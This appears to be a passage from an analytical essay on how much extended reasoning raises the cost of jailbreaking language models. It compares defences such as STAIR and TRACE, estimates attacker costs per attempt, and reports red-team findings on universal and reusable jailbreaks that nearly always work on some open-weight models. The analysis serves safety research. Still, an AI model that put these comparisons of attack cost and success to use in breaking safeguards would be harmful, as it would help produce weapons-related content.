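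They ran seven attacks on 120 harmful requests. The table includes a plain safety reminder in the prompt, which adds no reasoning. The second-to-last column shows the share of harmless but sensitive prompts that the model answered fully, averaged over two benchmarks. The last column shows the average reasoning length in ordinary harmless conversations.

| Defence | Average attack success | Attacker's effort multiplied by | Harmless prompts answered fully | Reasoning tokens per harmless turn |
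|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 74.9% | 1 | 93.0% | none |
| Safety reminder | 44.0% | 1.7–4.1 | 61.1% | none |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 1.6–8.1 | 53.1% | 594 |
| TRACE | 14.5% | 3.1–121.9 | 93.3% | 251 |

STAIR's effect depended heavily on the attack. It multiplied the effort by 8.1 for Crescendo, but by only 1.6 for an attack called ICON, slightly less than the plain reminder did. It also added almost 600 tokens to each harmless turn, and more than 1,200 to the longest 5%. The model stopped fully answering nearly half of the sensitive but harmless prompts, and on one of the two benchmarks it fully answered only 44.1%.

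STAIR also allocates its reasoning poorly. During attacks, it averaged 825 tokens when it answered and 224 when it refused. TRACE averaged 403 tokens when it answered and 687 when it refused, so it reasoned longer about the dangerous cases. TRACE blocked more attacks than STAIR and used less than half as much reasoning on harmless turns, which suggests that what a model reasons about matters more than how long it reasons.

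The top figure of 121.9 should be treated with caution. It comes from ICON, against which TRACE failed on only two of 120 requests (1.7%). One more failure would have reduced the index to about 81. TRACE was also trained on conversations from five attacks, including ICON. On the two attacks not used in training, the effort rose by factors of 6.5 and 3.1.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because the defences had different training data. The attackers also had not adapted to TRACE, and the paper acknowledges that someone who knew its list of warning signs could write prompts to avoid them.

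### An exchange rate

How much attacker effort does a given amount of extra thinking buy? Suppose thinking cuts the chance of success per try from 1% to 0.1%. By the formula for repeated independent tries, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after

ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 tries without the extra thinking, and

ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 tries with it.

These starting rates are realistic for current models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists a 1.4% chance of a break per attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons and 2.9% on biological weapons. In the company's public contest in November 2026, the rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the hardest of 24 models to 11.4% for the easiest. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 231 of them for an even chance of breaking the hardest model and six for the easiest.

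To put a price on the extra tries, assume that an answer takes 500 tokens, that the extra thinking adds 2,000, and that tokens cost $10 per million. The attacker's bill for an even chance rises from

69 × 500 = 34,500 tokens, or about 35 cents, to

693 × 2,500 = 1,732,500 tokens, or about $17.

That is a 50-fold increase, because the attacker needs ten times as many tries and each reply is five times as long. A million honest requests need two billion extra tokens, which cost $20,000 at the same price. The thinking adds as much to one attacker's bill as to the cost of 849 honest requests.

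A bill of $17 will not deter anyone who seriously wants to cause harm. The number of attempts may matter more, because 693 attempts at a dangerous request give a company many more chances to notice and close the account. An attacker who has downloaded the model can run the attempts overnight without that risk.

A tenfold reduction is also optimistic. OpenAI's human attackers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level of thinking as at the lowest. Halving a 1% success rate raises the number of attempts needed for a 50% chance of success from 69 to 139, while honest users still pay for the same 2,000 tokens.

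Users often want long thinking anyway because it improves the answers to hard questions, and any safety it brings then adds no cost. The developer can also cut the cost by reserving long thinking for suspicious requests. If a cheap screen sent only one honest request in a hundred to the longer process, the $20,000 would fall to $200. But an attack that got past the screen would again have a 1% chance of success per try, so the value of the saving depends on how well the screen works against an attacker who is trying to fool it.

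### Jailbreaks that work more than once

The calculation assumes that the attacker starts again with every request. An attacker who finds a prompt that works on most requests can reuse it. If finding the prompt costs $1,000 and the attacker uses it for 1,000 requests, the search adds $1 to the cost of each request.

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, has estimated the cost of that search. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. They built attacks by combining known techniques, choosing 1,000 combinations at random and 500 with guidance from one experienced attacker. The last column gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search.

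| Target | Reasoning level | Found among 1,000 random | Found among 500 guided | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grok 4.5 | high | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | medium, then high | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | medium, then high | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

Timm and colleagues write that higher reasoning levels generally make models harder to jailbreak, and they chose high settings to test the models near their most robust. But Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed even at their highest available level, which they used throughout. The two models that resisted the attacks ran at medium in the first round, and at high only against attacks that had succeeded at medium. Differences in reasoning level therefore can't explain the more than hundredfold difference in cost. Safety training and separate filters on prompts, thinking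 and answers are more likely explanations, though the test doesn't distinguish their effects.

Knowing which attacks to try raised the share that were universal from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attacker therefore needed about 12 times fewer candidates to find each universal attack on Grok, and about 26 times fewer on Gemini. In this test, that knowledge came from a person, not from a model's computation, but an attacking model that could learn the same lessons from its failures would have a similar advantage.

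The prices are estimates of how hard a jailbreak is to find with FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the group's announcement, adds that they are not market prices. It also says that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every field, but the technical report requires success in only one field, and most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound for random search with these techniques. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because these cost too much to run at this scale, but they note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

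Two further FAR.AI tests found even less resistance in open-weight models. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) sent harmful requests to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which refused all of them in plain form. Three fixed attacks, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of a person's time, then succeeded on 99.6% to 100% of requests. The 15-minute attack was the most successful. It had already been published for an earlier DeepSeek model and worked without changes.

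In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine reported a similar result in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly, and with up to 99.4% when the attack used the same short piece of text every time.

Against models like these, an attacker doesn't need a reasoning model, a scored search or hundreds of tries. Even if longer thinking cut such an attack's success rate from 99% to 10%, the attacker would need only seven tries for an even chance of success. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, so a published attack may keep working on them indefinitely.

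### Scoring refusals and answers together

FAR.AI's prices don't account for how safeguards inconvenience honest users. The Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, does so by combining the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests that it answers. The harmful requests concern only subjects that almost everyone condemns. Four of the five component tests are public, and the company wrote the fifth to check whether models still refuse under common jailbreak techniques. The company tests commercial models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, as a motivated attacker would.

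The combined score gives more weight to refusals, which is defensible for requests about weapons but complicates comparisons of thinking levels. With a simple weighted average, a model that refused ten percentage points more of the harmful requests and answered ten points fewer of the harmless ones would score higher, even though it had only become more cautious. It is therefore better to look at the two rates separately when judging the effect of longer thinking.

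The score also leaves out how many tries an attacker needs and how many tokens the model uses. Two models could have the same score even if one used 5,000 reasoning tokens on every harmless question and the other answered immediately. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions. Running one model at several reasoning levels, and publishing its token use beside both rates, would show how many extra tokens any gain in safety requires.
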